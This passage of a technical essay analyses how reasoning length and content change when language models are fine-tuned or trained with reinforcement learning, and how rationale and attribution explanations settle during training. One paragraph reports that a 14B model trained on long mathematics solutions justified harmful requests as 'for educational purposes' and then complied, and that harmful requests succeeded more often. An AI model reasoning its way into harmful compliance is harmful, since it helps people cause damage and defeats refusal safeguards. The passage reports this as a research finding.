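| 160 (2) | 93.4%, 6.1k | 55.3%, 19.0k | 48.2%, 16.6k | 51.7%, 14.1k |
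| 320 (4) | 94.9%, 5.4k | 61.3%, 17.4k | 53.3%, 13.4k | 60.0%, 10.0k |
| 480 (6) | 94.9%, 5.4k | 66.8%, 16.0k | 54.9%, 12.8k | 63.6%, 9.4k |
| 640 (8) | 95.3%, 5.3k | 66.0%, 16.6k | 54.5%, 12.6k | 63.4%, 9.0k |

Ren and colleagues call the accuracy pattern "dip-and-recovery" and observe that the longest responses tend to come with the weakest performance. This observation fits MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond better than AIME24 and LiveCodeBench. On AIME24, responses were longest at step 20, when accuracy had risen by about ten points. On LiveCodeBench, they were longest at step 40, after accuracy had recovered.

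A quarter of the way through the first epoch, the model writes twenty times as much as before on MATH500 and gets more answers wrong. The dip is over by the end of that epoch, so a developer who saved one checkpoint per epoch would miss it. Those checkpoints would all show accuracy on the four tests at or above its starting level, and length that jumps once and then declines gently.

At step 20, the average MATH500 response had 22,700 tokens, although no training solution had more than 16,384, so the model was not copying the length of its examples. This may be because a 10,000-token solution contains thousands of examples of how to continue and only one of how to stop, so the model learns to continue first.

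Correct answers were also long during the surge. The evaluation cut responses off at 32,768 tokens. Even if every wrong answer on MATH500 at step 20 had reached that limit, the correct answers would still have had to average about 18,000 tokens to produce the overall mean.

The published lengths are means over correct and wrong answers together, so it is harder to tell how much of the later fall comes from answers getting shorter and how much from more answers being correct. On MATH500, the mean fell from 7,300 tokens at step 40 to 5,300 at the end, but correct answers might not have shortened at all. If they averaged about 3,900 tokens at both checkpoints and wrong answers always ran to the limit, the means would be 7,300 and 5,200. On GPQA-Diamond, the change in accuracy could explain a fall of at most about 7,400 tokens. The actual fall from step 40 was 10,200, so correct answers, wrong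 answers or both got shorter.

The same rise and fall appeared with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and with 20,480 programming solutions in place of the mathematics. In the programming run, LiveCodeBench responses peaked at 29,300 tokens at step 40, when accuracy had fallen to 16.2 per cent. By the end of the run, responses were down to 11,000 tokens and accuracy was 66.9 per cent.

Responses can grow longer again when training is more aggressive. Ren and colleagues ran the 14B model for 16 epochs under three other schedules. With the original peak learning rate and a gradual decay, performance held steady or kept improving. With the same rate held constant, scores on some tests outside mathematics fell late in training. With the rate doubled and held constant, accuracy dropped broadly, even in mathematics, and responses grew longer again. Some of the constant-rate runs also had the early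 dip, so the decaying learning rate can't be its only cause.

### Fewer second thoughts

To see what the extra tokens contained, Ren and colleagues counted fixed phrases in the responses, among them "wait", "actually" and "mistake" for backtracking, and "check", "verify" and "make sure" for self-checking. These are the rates per 1,000 tokens at three checkpoints of one run of the 14B model:

| | Backtracking, correct answers | Backtracking, wrong answers | Self-checking, correct answers | Self-checking, wrong answers |
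|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, step 40 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, step 160 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, step 640 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, step 40 | 14.7 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, step 160 | 8.4 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, step 640 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Responses also became shorter, so the number of backtracking phrases per response fell faster than their rate. Multiplying the rate by mean response length gives roughly 400 backtracking phrases in the average LiveCodeBench response at step 40 and between 100 and 130 at the end.

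The paper describes correct responses as containing more self-checking as performance recovers. Correct responses did contain more self-checking than wrong ones, but the rate in correct responses did not increase over time. On LiveCodeBench it held steady until step 160 and then dropped, and on GPQA-Diamond it declined from step 40 onwards. By the end, the gap between correct and wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond had nearly closed. So the clearest trend in content is that the model reconsidered less often, and there is little sign that it learned to check more.

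Phrase counts are a crude measure of reasoning. The list for programming counts "simulate" as self-checking and the names of common algorithms as a change of strategy, whether or not the model changed anything. Worse, a model can write that it is checking without doing so. On one number theory problem, the smallest model in the study, with 1.7 billion parameters, repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens, which a phrase count would score as extensive self-checking.

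A second measurement uses fixed text, so it has no sampling noise. Ren and colleagues took 11 long solutions from the training data, about 122,000 tokens in all, and compared the probabilities that the trained 14B and 1.7B models gave to each token. The larger model gave the higher probability to 89.2 per cent of them. Its largest advantages were concentrated on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which suggests that the small model had learned the local calculations better than when to reconsider. Developers could make the same comparison between two checkpoints of one model.

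Training also changed the content of the reasoning. When Ren and colleagues gave the models harmful requests, the base model often refused briefly. After training on long mathematics solutions, the 14B model tended to begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then comply. A phrase detector found this pattern in 6.3 per cent of the base model's responses and 67.3 per cent of the trained model's, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20.0 to 53.7 per cent. After training on the same problems without the long reasoning, the pattern appeared in 31.0 per cent of responses and 23.3 per cent of harmful requests succeeded. The detector flags any response with more than two markers in its reasoning, so some of the increase may simply reflect longer responses. Even so, a developer who tracked only mathematical reasoning would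 have missed this new line of argument, which matters more than the change in length.

### Length under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for each, so it has no example whose length it could copy. Its solutions can therefore become longer or shorter during training.

Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm updates the model on unfinished responses, 8,000 tokens at a time, up to a limit of 24,000, so that processors don't sit idle while the longest responses finish. Response length rose, dipped, recovered and then stabilised at a higher level than with the standard algorithm, PPO. They take this as a sign that the model kept refining how it reasons. However, they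 base this on one length curve and don't count what the responses contained. A model that went through a phase of repeating itself could also produce that curve.

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, wanted shorter responses and put length into the reward. For every training problem they store h, the length of the shortest correct response so far. A new response of length L receives a length reward of

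f = cos(min(π/2 · L/h, π)).

The length reward is 0 for a response as long as the record, 0.87 for one a third as long, and −1 for one twice as long. A correct answer earns a further 1 and loses at most 0.7 for length, while a wrong answer gains nothing for being short, so every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Because the record can only fall, a length that earned a bonus in one epoch may earn a penalty in the next.

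Huang and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters for five epochs. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average length across three mathematics tests fell from 7,710 tokens to 3,937, while accuracy fell from 64.1 to 62.2 per cent. Length fell steadily on the training problems but began to level off around epoch 4 on the validation problems, leaving only one more epoch to confirm the plateau. Huang and colleagues think the levelling off may indicate that the models would overfit if training continued.

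*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shortens a model's answers while treating accuracy as a condition to meet. Each step compares the model's accuracy on a small batch with that of a frozen copy of the original. If the model has fallen too far behind, the update trains it to answer correctly. Otherwise, the update trains it to answer more briefly. When length stops falling, a second stage improves accuracy while holding length near the level reached.

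A model can reach the same answer through different written reasoning at different points in training. For one school-level problem from the GSM8K test set, Wu and colleagues show responses from successive checkpoints that all reach the same correct answer. The early responses work through the problem in detail and check themselves repeatedly, while the later ones are compact and direct. Wu and colleagues suggest keeping all the checkpoints so that users can choose how much explanation they want. The example doesn't show whether the shorter responses are more faithful accounts than the longer ones.

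They describe this control over length as preserving correctness, which is truer of averages than of individual problems. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GSM8K responses shrank from 1,869 to 1,172 tokens while accuracy went from 84.4 to 84.6 per cent. But among the problems whose responses became shorter, accuracy fell on 20.0 per cent and rose on 24.4 per cent. With Qwen3-4B, average length across the tests fell by 45 per cent and accuracy fell by nearly three points.

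Wu and colleagues also measure redundancy, by compressing each response with the file-compression program gzip and dividing the compressed size by the original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a low ratio means a lot of repetition. Their method raised the ratio on GSM8K from 0.356 to 0.423. Part of this increase would be expected from any shortening, because short texts contain less repetition to compress. ThinkPrune-1k, another shortening method, is a fairer comparison because its GSM8K responses were about the same length (1,128 tokens). Its ratio was 0.388, so two models can write equally long rationales with different amounts of repetition.

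### How the objective sets the length

In supervised fine-tuning, the final length depends heavily on the solutions the model learns to reproduce. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on several sets of about 20,000 solutions, and all but one set answered mathematics problems. The exception was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. These are the results at the last checkpoint:

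| Training solutions | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.8%, 0.9k | 12.0%, 4.6k |
| Long, by Qwen3-32B | 90.1%, 6.6k | 47.7%, 19.2k |
| Long, by DeepSeek-R1 | 92.8%, 4.3k | 40.0%, 16.9k |
| Long, for Countdown | 87.6%, 2.5k | 26.0%, 11.5k |
| By Qwen3-32B, with the long reasoning removed | 77.4%, 1.0k | 13.3%, 4.7k |
| Short, written by people, of mixed quality | 72.5%, 0.6k | 7.0%, 1.2k |

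Depending on its training, the same model wrote between 1,200 and 19,200 tokens on the same test. On AIME24, the model trained on short solutions of mixed quality wrote about a quarter as much as the base model and got fewer answers right, so a drop in length doesn't by itself show that a model's reasoning has improved.

Reinforcement learning can influence length even when the reward ignores it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 models and that Huang and colleagues used for theirs. It samples several responses to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is positive for responses that did better than the group and negative for the rest. In the original formula, GRPO then spreads this number evenly over the tokens of the response:

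weight per token = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation × number of tokens).

Take two wrong responses that each receive a total penalty of 1. If one has 100 tokens, training pushes down each of them with a weight of 0.01. If the other has 1,000 tokens, the weight is 0.001. Every token in the long mistake gets off ten times more lightly, including the "wait" that kept it going. For correct responses the effect runs the other way, since a total bonus of 1 strengthens each token of a 100-token answer ten times as much as each token of a 1,000-token answer. The formula therefore favours long wrong answers and short right ones. The net effect on average length depends on how often the model is right. (If all responses to a problem are wrong, they all equal the group mean and there is no push at all.)

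Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed dropping the division by length. Every token then carries the same weight, so the 1,000-token mistake receives ten times the total penalty of the 100-token one, and length no longer reduces the penalty per token.

Their point offered another possible explanation for a well-known result. DeepSeek had reported earlier that year that the responses of R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, grew steadily longer as the model improved, and presented this as the model learning to take more time to think. Some of that growth may have been useful reasoning, but an objective that penalizes long wrong answers less would also produce some growth, and average length alone can't separate the two. Responses can also grow without the division by length. Fan and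 colleagues used a loss that weights tokens individually, and their model's responses still ended up longer than those from standard PPO.

GRPO can also make responses shorter. When Huang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with only the reward for correct answers, its response length still fell from 7,710 tokens to 5,674, and its accuracy rose to 66.0 per cent. That drop was more than half of the reduction they achieved with a length reward included. The share was about 85 per cent for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and about 26 per cent for DeepScaleR-1.5B. They suspect that responses shortened because the training problems were relatively easy, but they didn't test this. Their explanation would fit the formula above, which favours shorter responses when most answers are right, provided their version kept the division by length.

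Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel out a change in the weight of the length reward. With the length reward at a tenth of its normal weight, responses averaged 3,934 tokens, almost exactly the same as at full weight. Huang and colleagues suspect GRPO's normalisation is the cause. Suppose two responses are both correct and have length rewards of 0.8 and 0.2. At full weight their total rewards are 1.8 and 1.2, which GRPO converts to +1 and −1. At a tenth of the weight the totals are 1.08 and 1.02, which GRPO also converts to +1 and −1. Whenever all responses in a group are correct, the weight of the length reward has no effect, so a developer can't infer from a small coefficient that the pressure on length was mild.

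### What a length plateau can indicate

Within one run on fixed data, a plateau in length is somewhat informative. For the 14B model of Ren and colleagues, length and accuracy levelled off together after about step 480. By then, both had left the early phase, when a checkpoint is a poor guide to the finished model. A later rise in length is also a useful warning sign, since it came with a broad loss of accuracy under the most aggressive schedule. Length is very easy to log, so it is worth tracking even if it only shows where to look more closely.

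But a length curve can also be flat because the responses have nowhere to go. The four Qwen3 models below had the same training data and schedule, and the figures are for AIME24, with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

| Model | Step 40 | Step 640 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.7%, 32.0k | 5.0%, 29.9k |
| 4B | 15.3%, 28.6k | 30.7%, 23.2k |
| 8B | 21.7%, 27.5k | 47.7%, 19.2k |
| 14B | 38.0%, 23.6k | 66.0%, 16.9k |

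The 1.7B model's response length changed the least of the four, by about 7 per cent over 600 steps, but only because its responses were at or near the length limit almost throughout. Its stable length is therefore not evidence that its reasoning had settled, and its accuracy never got back above the base model's 5.7 per cent. Plotting the share of responses that reach the limit would make this problem easy to see.

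The training procedure can also keep length stable. In the second stage of Constraint-Rectified Training, stable length is part of the objective. A falling learning rate can flatten a length curve, as it can a drift curve. In Ren and colleagues' default run, the learning rate had fallen to roughly a fifth of its peak by step 480.

Content can also change while length stays the same. A model could replace one bad argument with another of the same length, or a useful check with one that tests nothing, without changing the median or spread of lengths. Of the measures above, only the comparison of content between and within checkpoints is designed to detect this directly. If length has levelled off but G has not fallen to near zero, the model's reasons are still changing.

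A practical way to test whether the written reasoning has settled is to resume training from a checkpoint on the plateau for a few hundred steps, at a moderate, constant learning rate, and repeat the measurements on the same probe set. If the median length of correct answers and the content stay the same, and few responses reach the length limit, the reasoning has settled for that objective and that data. A different reward or a different set of worked solutions could still change its length.

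## Why explanations settle, and how they settle on the wrong evidence

An attribution depends on the model's parameters, so a falling learning rate can flatten a drift curve regardless of what the model has learned. Explanations can also stabilize for less trivial reasons, and in models that select their own evidence, training can lock in a poor selection.

### Parameters that stop moving

In plain gradient descent, each step changes the parameters θ by the rule

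θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ,

where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. A common schedule lowers η in a straight line from its peak to zero. In a five-epoch run, the average learning rate is then 90 per cent of the peak in the first epoch and 10 per cent in the last. If the gradients stayed the same throughout, the parameters would move only a ninth as far in the last epoch as in the first.

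Cosine drift can shrink even faster than parameter movement. For small movements, the angle between two attribution vectors is roughly proportional to the distance the parameters moved, and cosine drift is about half the square of that angle. A ninth of the movement therefore gives about an eighty-first of the cosine drift.

A developer can see how much of a fall in drift comes from the learning-rate schedule by dividing the angle between the attributions at two checkpoints by the distance between the checkpoints' parameters. If this ratio is as high late in the run as it was early on, the explanations are still as sensitive to parameter changes, and a higher learning rate would probably make them drift again.

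Parameters can also slow down at a constant learning rate, because gradients shrink as the model fits its training data. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a loss of −ln p for each example, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The gradient for that example contains the factor 1 − p, so an example at p = 0.99 contributes a gradient about a tenth as large as one at p = 0.9. Adam, a widely used optimizer, weakens this effect by rescaling the gradients.

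### Weights that keep growing but stop turning

A simple network that already classifies every training example correctly can always lower its cross-entropy loss further by scaling up its weights, so with unlimited training the weights grow without bound. *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, the model's behaviour still can't keep changing forever, because the direction of the weight vector, W/‖W‖, converges even as its length goes to infinity.

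The proof's assumptions are restrictive. The network has to be homogeneous, which means that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. This excludes networks with biases or skip connections, and so nearly every current language model. The proof also assumes that the task has two classes and that training follows the gradient of the whole dataset in infinitely small steps. It covers only the part of training after the total loss is so low that the network must be classifying every example correctly. A technical condition also rules out functions that make the weights spiral endlessly.

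Ji and Telgarsky proved that for networks that are also sufficiently smooth, the gradient of the loss eventually points along the same line as the weights. They mention saliency maps, which show the gradient for each part of an input, as a practical reason this matters. If gradients did not converge in direction, these maps could keep changing however long training lasted.

Their theorem concerns gradients with respect to the weights, but a saliency map uses gradients with respect to the input. In a homogeneous network, scaling up the weights multiplies all the input gradients for an example by the same factor, which cancels when attributions are converted into shares. The shares then depend only on the direction of the weights, so they settle when the direction does. The exception is a network whose input gradients jump at the limiting direction, which can happen with ReLU, a common unit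 that switches abruptly between off and on.

Convergence in direction can be extremely slow. Consider a hypothetical model whose two weights after t steps are w(t) = (ln t, 1). (Gradient descent produces this kind of logarithmic growth in linear classifiers on separable data.) The first weight grows without bound while the second stays constant, so the direction approaches (1, 0). The remaining angle is arctan(1/ln t). For the input (1, 1), gradient×input attributes ln t to the first feature and 1 to the second.

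| Step t | Angle to the limit | Share of the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.5° | 0.30 |
| 100 | 12.3° | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 8.2° | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 6.2° | 0.10 |
| Limit | 0° | 0 |

At t = 1,000, one more step turns the weights by about 0.001 degrees, so drift from step to step is practically zero even though the weights are still 8.2 degrees from their limiting direction. Widely spaced checkpoints hardly help. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the cosine drift is only about 0.0006, and the rank drift is exactly zero because the first feature ranks first throughout. Comparing every checkpoint with the last one doesn't reveal the problem either, since the last one is still 6.2 degrees from the limit. Getting within one degree would take about 10²⁵ steps.

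A developer therefore cannot infer from small drift that the explanation is close to what it would be at the end of training. The attribution at step 10,000 may still be correct for the model at that step.

Ji and Telgarsky leave open how fast real networks converge. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network's margins (its scaled confidence in each correct label) appeared to converge. Margins also appeared to converge in DenseNet and ResNet, which the theory doesn't cover because they have skip connections and biases. But they divided the learning rate by the current loss, so it grew as the loss fell, and they used neither momentum nor weight decay. A conventional schedule lowers the learning rate during training and may stop the weights long before their direction has converged.

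The limit itself can also favour a shortcut. For deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers, Ji and Telgarsky show that the limit is the linear predictor with the widest margin, meaning that the nearest training example is as far as possible from the decision boundary. If every positive example has the features (3, 1) and every negative one (−3, −1), where the first feature is a shortcut and the second a good reason, both features predict the label perfectly. The widest-margin weights are proportional to (3, 1), so gradient×input gives the shortcut 3 × 3 = 9 and the good reason 1 × 1 = 1, a 90 per cent share for the shortcut. Training for longer brings the model closer to this explanation.

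### Models that select their own evidence

Extracted rationales settle through a different mechanism because the explanation is part of the model. One component, the selector (often called the generator or extractor), reads the whole input and chooses which words the predictor receives. Developers usually train the two together on labels alone, with no data on which words people would choose.

The loss needs a second term because otherwise the selector could pass on every word. The objective in Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), *What to Learn, and How*, is the prediction loss plus λ times the size of the selection, so each selected word adds a penalty of λ. With this penalty, they note, the selector often collapses to selecting everything or nothing. Early in training, the predictor can't yet use any word, so selecting one adds to the loss without improving the prediction. If λ is large, the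 selector drops every word, and a predictor that receives nothing can never learn to use them. If λ is small, selecting everything adds little to the loss and gives the predictor every word.

The rationales of a collapsed selector have zero drift. As a partial remedy for collapse, Carton and colleagues first train the predictor on full texts, so that it can already make some use of words when the selector starts being penalized for selecting them. They call this an engineering trick and say only that it appears to help.

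A more common penalty fixes the length in advance:

Ω = λ₁ |share of words selected − s| + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words).

The first term pulls the share of text selected towards a preset value s, and the second discourages selecting scattered words. In its main comparisons, *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adjusted s to give selections of about 15 per cent of the text, and all the methods selected between 14.4 and 16.1 per cent. A stable selection length in such a model therefore reflects only the value of s.

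The preset can also force irrelevant words into the rationale. Liu, Deng and colleagues report precision and recall which imply that annotators marked only about 9 per cent of the text in hotel reviews labelled for cleanliness. Even a selector that found all of those words would have to fill about 40 per cent of its selection with other words.

### Interlocking

Even with a sensible length, the selector and predictor can keep each other stuck on poor evidence, which Yu and colleagues (2021) call interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. The predictor learns only from what the selector passes on, so it becomes good at using a poor selection but not a better one. Switching to the better evidence would then raise the loss, so training keeps the selector on the poor selection.

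They illustrate the trap with a game between the two components. The table below gives their numbers as losses and uses phrases from the film review instead of their two sentences.

| | Predictor adapted to "dull dialogue" | Predictor adapted to "two hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks "dull dialogue" | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks "two hours" | 20 | 2 |

Suppose the model starts in the bottom right corner, with a loss of 2. Changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20. The best outcome, a loss of 1, requires both to change at once, so the model stays with "two hours".

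Gradual change doesn't get the selector from "two hours" to "dull dialogue" either. Let p be the probability that the selector picks "dull dialogue". A predictor adapted to that phrase has an average loss of 20 − 19p, and one adapted to "two hours" has an average loss of 2 + 8p. If the predictor always adapts as well as it can, the loss is the lower of these two values. It starts at 2 when p = 0, rises to about 7.3 at p = ⅔, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Any selector that starts below ⅔ will move back towards "two hours".

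Yu and colleagues prove that the loss always has this humped (concave) shape. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in the selector's probabilities, and taking the lowest of these lines at each point gives a curve that can bend downwards but never upwards. The low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice. Which end a run reaches can depend on where it starts, so separate runs may settle on different evidence.

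A more versatile predictor makes the hump smaller. With a predictor whose loss is 1.5 on "dull dialogue" and 2.5 on "two hours", the loss rises only from 2 to about 2.4 before falling, and a little randomness in the selection may be enough to get over the hump. This is presumably why training the predictor on full texts first helps.

Yu and colleagues' own fix, A2R (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor that takes the whole text as input, with each word weighted by the selector's score. The selector learns through this second predictor, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. Because every word gets some weight, the second predictor can respond to evidence that the selector currently leaves out. After training, only the first predictor, which receives the selection, is used.

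They tested A2R on beer reviews by provoking the trap in two ways. In the first test, the predictor trained for 10 to 20 epochs on the first sentence of each review alone, before joint training began. The first sentence is usually about the beer's appearance, while the labels concerned its aroma or palate (how it feels in the mouth). In the second test, they put a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, and the choice between them matched the label in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. The F1 score measures overlap with the words that annotators marked, from 0 to 100. These are some of the results:

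| Aspect and test | Standard: accuracy | Standard: F1 | Standard: first sentence selected | A2R: accuracy | A2R: F1 | A2R: first sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 epochs | 82.6% | 61.5 | 14.5% | 84.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 20 epochs | 76.8% | 11.0 | 80.5% | 80.0% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 epochs | 77.3% | 5.5 | 63.9% | 82.8% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate, 20 epochs | 75.6% | 0.6 | 100.0% | 76.7% | 0.6 | 97.0% |
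| Aroma, punctuation 70% | 84.7% | 63.4 | 12.6% | 85.5% | 69.0 | 12.2% |
| Aroma, punctuation 80% | 83.3% | 3.4 | 99.9% | 85.8% | 53.2 | 29.8% |

The last two rows are the most worrying because accuracy gave little warning of the problem, as with the marker words in Dhayalkar's experiment. When the punctuation became a slightly better clue, the standard model's accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, but its F1 score fell by 60. The model had switched to the first sentence almost every time, although the proper evidence would have predicted the label better.

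A2R helped in nearly all the tests, but it failed completely on palate after 20 epochs of training on the first sentence. It also failed there when Yu and colleagues removed the penalty that ties the two predictors together. In theory, that version should not interlock, so they suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) adds that A2R isn't guaranteed to avoid interlocking and that its penalty weight has to be tuned, though Yu and colleagues found that weights from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well.

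The trap also occurs in training runs that have not been rigged. On the ordinary beer reviews, the standard model trained on aroma or palate selected the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20 per cent of cases throughout the first seven epochs. A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate. It made no real difference on appearance (72.8 and 72.9), which showed no severe interlocking.

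### Selectors that make the decision themselves

Yu and colleagues credit selector–predictor models with "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the predictor, but the selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can still influence which words are selected.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can predict accurately while giving rationales that don't explain its decisions. A selector could work out the label itself, then select the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. The predictor would only need to count words, so the model could be as accurate as an ordinary classifier, but the rationale would be worthless. A selector could also hide the code by picking three strongly positive or negative words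 that fit a decision it has already made. The rationale would then look sensible, but it still wouldn't show how the model reached its decision.

They also trained two models to rate film-review sentences on a five-point scale, then replaced single words in the sentences without changing the meaning. Among the edits that left the prediction unchanged, 33.5 per cent altered the rationale of one model and 22.6 per cent altered that of the other. In the less stable model, over 70 per cent of the changes in selection involved words other than the edited one. Graduate students who tried to match rationales to the original and edited sentences got 45 of 80 right, close to guessing. Both models had finished training, so even a selector that has stopped changing during training can respond to tiny edits in ways that people can't predict.

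Selectors can develop such a code by accident. In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a model that correctly labelled a beer's aroma negative but gave a single hyphen as its rationale. They suggest that the selector happens to pick hyphens from some negative reviews early on, the predictor learns that a hyphen means "negative", and picking more hyphens then lowers the selector's loss. They call the general problem rationale shift.

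Their repair, DAR, trains an additional predictor on full texts, freezes it and requires that it also classify the selected words correctly. Training on full reviews doesn't teach this predictor to treat a hyphen as negative, so the code stops working. They report F1 scores up to 8.6 per cent better than those of the best earlier method. DAR should help much less against a shortcut in the data itself, such as the running time in the film reviews, because the frozen predictor would have learned the same shortcut.

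The idea behind DAR also suggests a check that needs no human annotation, which is to compare a predictor's performance on its selections with its performance on full texts. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained five standard models with different settings on hotel reviews, and the predictors that did better on full texts also had better rationales. A predictor that does well on its selections but badly on full reviews may have learned a code or settled on poor evidence. Five models on one dataset are weak support for a general rule, but the check takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint.

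A more radical fix is to stop the two components from adapting to each other. Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, keep a population of selectors, freeze each one and train a new predictor for it from scratch, so no selector can benefit from a predictor that has adapted to an earlier selection. They score each pair on accuracy and on the brevity and coherence of its selections, combine and randomly alter the better selectors, and repeat for 100 or 150 rounds.

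One experiment compared this method, GenSPP, with four others on HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech. FR shares layers between selector and predictor, MGR uses several selectors, and MCD and G-RAT use extra components that see the full text. In a second experiment, the selector first trained for ten epochs to signal the label by either selecting or skipping the first word.

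| Method | Rationale F1, normal start | Rationale F1, skewed start | Classification F1, normal start | Classification F1, skewed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 31.2 | 7.2 | 72.1 | 71.0 |
| MGR | 29.4 | 14.5 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| MCD | 27.9 | 13.9 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| G-RAT | 36.2 | 34.3 | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| GenSPP | 42.6 | 42.8 | 69.7 | 69.9 |

FR, MGR and MCD lost half or more of their rationale F1, while their classification scores barely changed. The skewed start did not affect GenSPP, but this result slightly overstates its robustness because only one selector in its initial population had that start. GenSPP was also the weakest classifier in the normal runs. Each of its runs took about 78 minutes instead of 4, on posts of at most 30 words.

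GenSPP also learned to select nothing from posts without hate speech. Ruggeri and Signorelli count this as an advantage over methods that preset the rationale's length, and an empty rationale is a reasonable way to show no evidence of hate. But it also means that the selector can make the decision, since the predictor only has to check whether it received any text. Removing interlocking therefore does not solve the problem that Zheng and colleagues describe.

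### Selections that stop improving too early

The remaining difficulty is the objective. Nearly all these methods use the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion, which looks for the selection Z that most reduces uncertainty about the label Y, in practice by minimising the predictor's cross-entropy. Liu, Deng and colleagues argue that this objective has diminishing returns, so it gives little further reward for completing a rationale that is already partly right.

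Suppose a restaurant review contains two positive phrases, each of which adds 3 to the score for "positive", and the model converts a score z to the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With neither phrase selected, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Selecting the first phrase lowers the loss to 0.049, and adding the second lowers it to 0.0025. The second phrase is as good a reason as the first, but finding it reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much. The selector may therefore stop changing when it has found one phrase and filled the rest of its quota with noise.

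Liu, Deng and colleagues looked for this effect in a trained model by replacing some of the words that annotators had marked in beer reviews with random words from the same review. As the proportion of marked words rose, accuracy improved and the loss fell, but both changed more slowly once that proportion passed about 60 per cent.

Their alternative, N2R (norm to rationale), trains the selector to maximise the length of the vector with which the predictor's encoder represents the selected text. The predictor still trains on cross-entropy. The idea is that a network responds strongly to features it has learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones, and in the same test the length of this vector kept growing past 60 per cent. These are the F1 scores, averaged over five seeds:

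| Dataset | MMI (standard) | N2R | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination did best on all four, which fits their explanation that MMI gives the stronger signal early in training and the norm gives the stronger one later. Storek and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, proposed a different fix that adds noise to the selected text during training. In the same comparison, it scored about the same as the standard model. That result may understate how well it works, since they designed it for a larger selector based on BERT, a pre-trained language model.

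The gains are modest and the benchmarks are weak. N2R beats the standard model by 2.9 points on aroma, but the standard model's score had a standard deviation of 10.4 across seeds. Ruggeri and Signorelli refused to use the beer and hotel reviews because they found that the training and test data overlapped, each test set had only 200 to 800 examples, and each text had a single annotator.

N2R also has no obvious way to escape interlocking. A predictor that has adapted to the wrong sentence should respond most strongly to that sentence, so the norm objective would reward the selector for continuing to pick it.

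## Whether repeated training runs settle on the same explanation

A single training run settles on only one of the explanations that the training procedure can produce, however many checkpoints the developer saves. Interlocked selectors can settle on different evidence depending on where they start, and so can ordinary classifiers, which have no selector.

### Equal accuracy for different reasons

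Several models can often fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A training procedure is underspecified when the data and the loss don't determine which of these models it will produce, so the result depends on incidental details such as the random seed.

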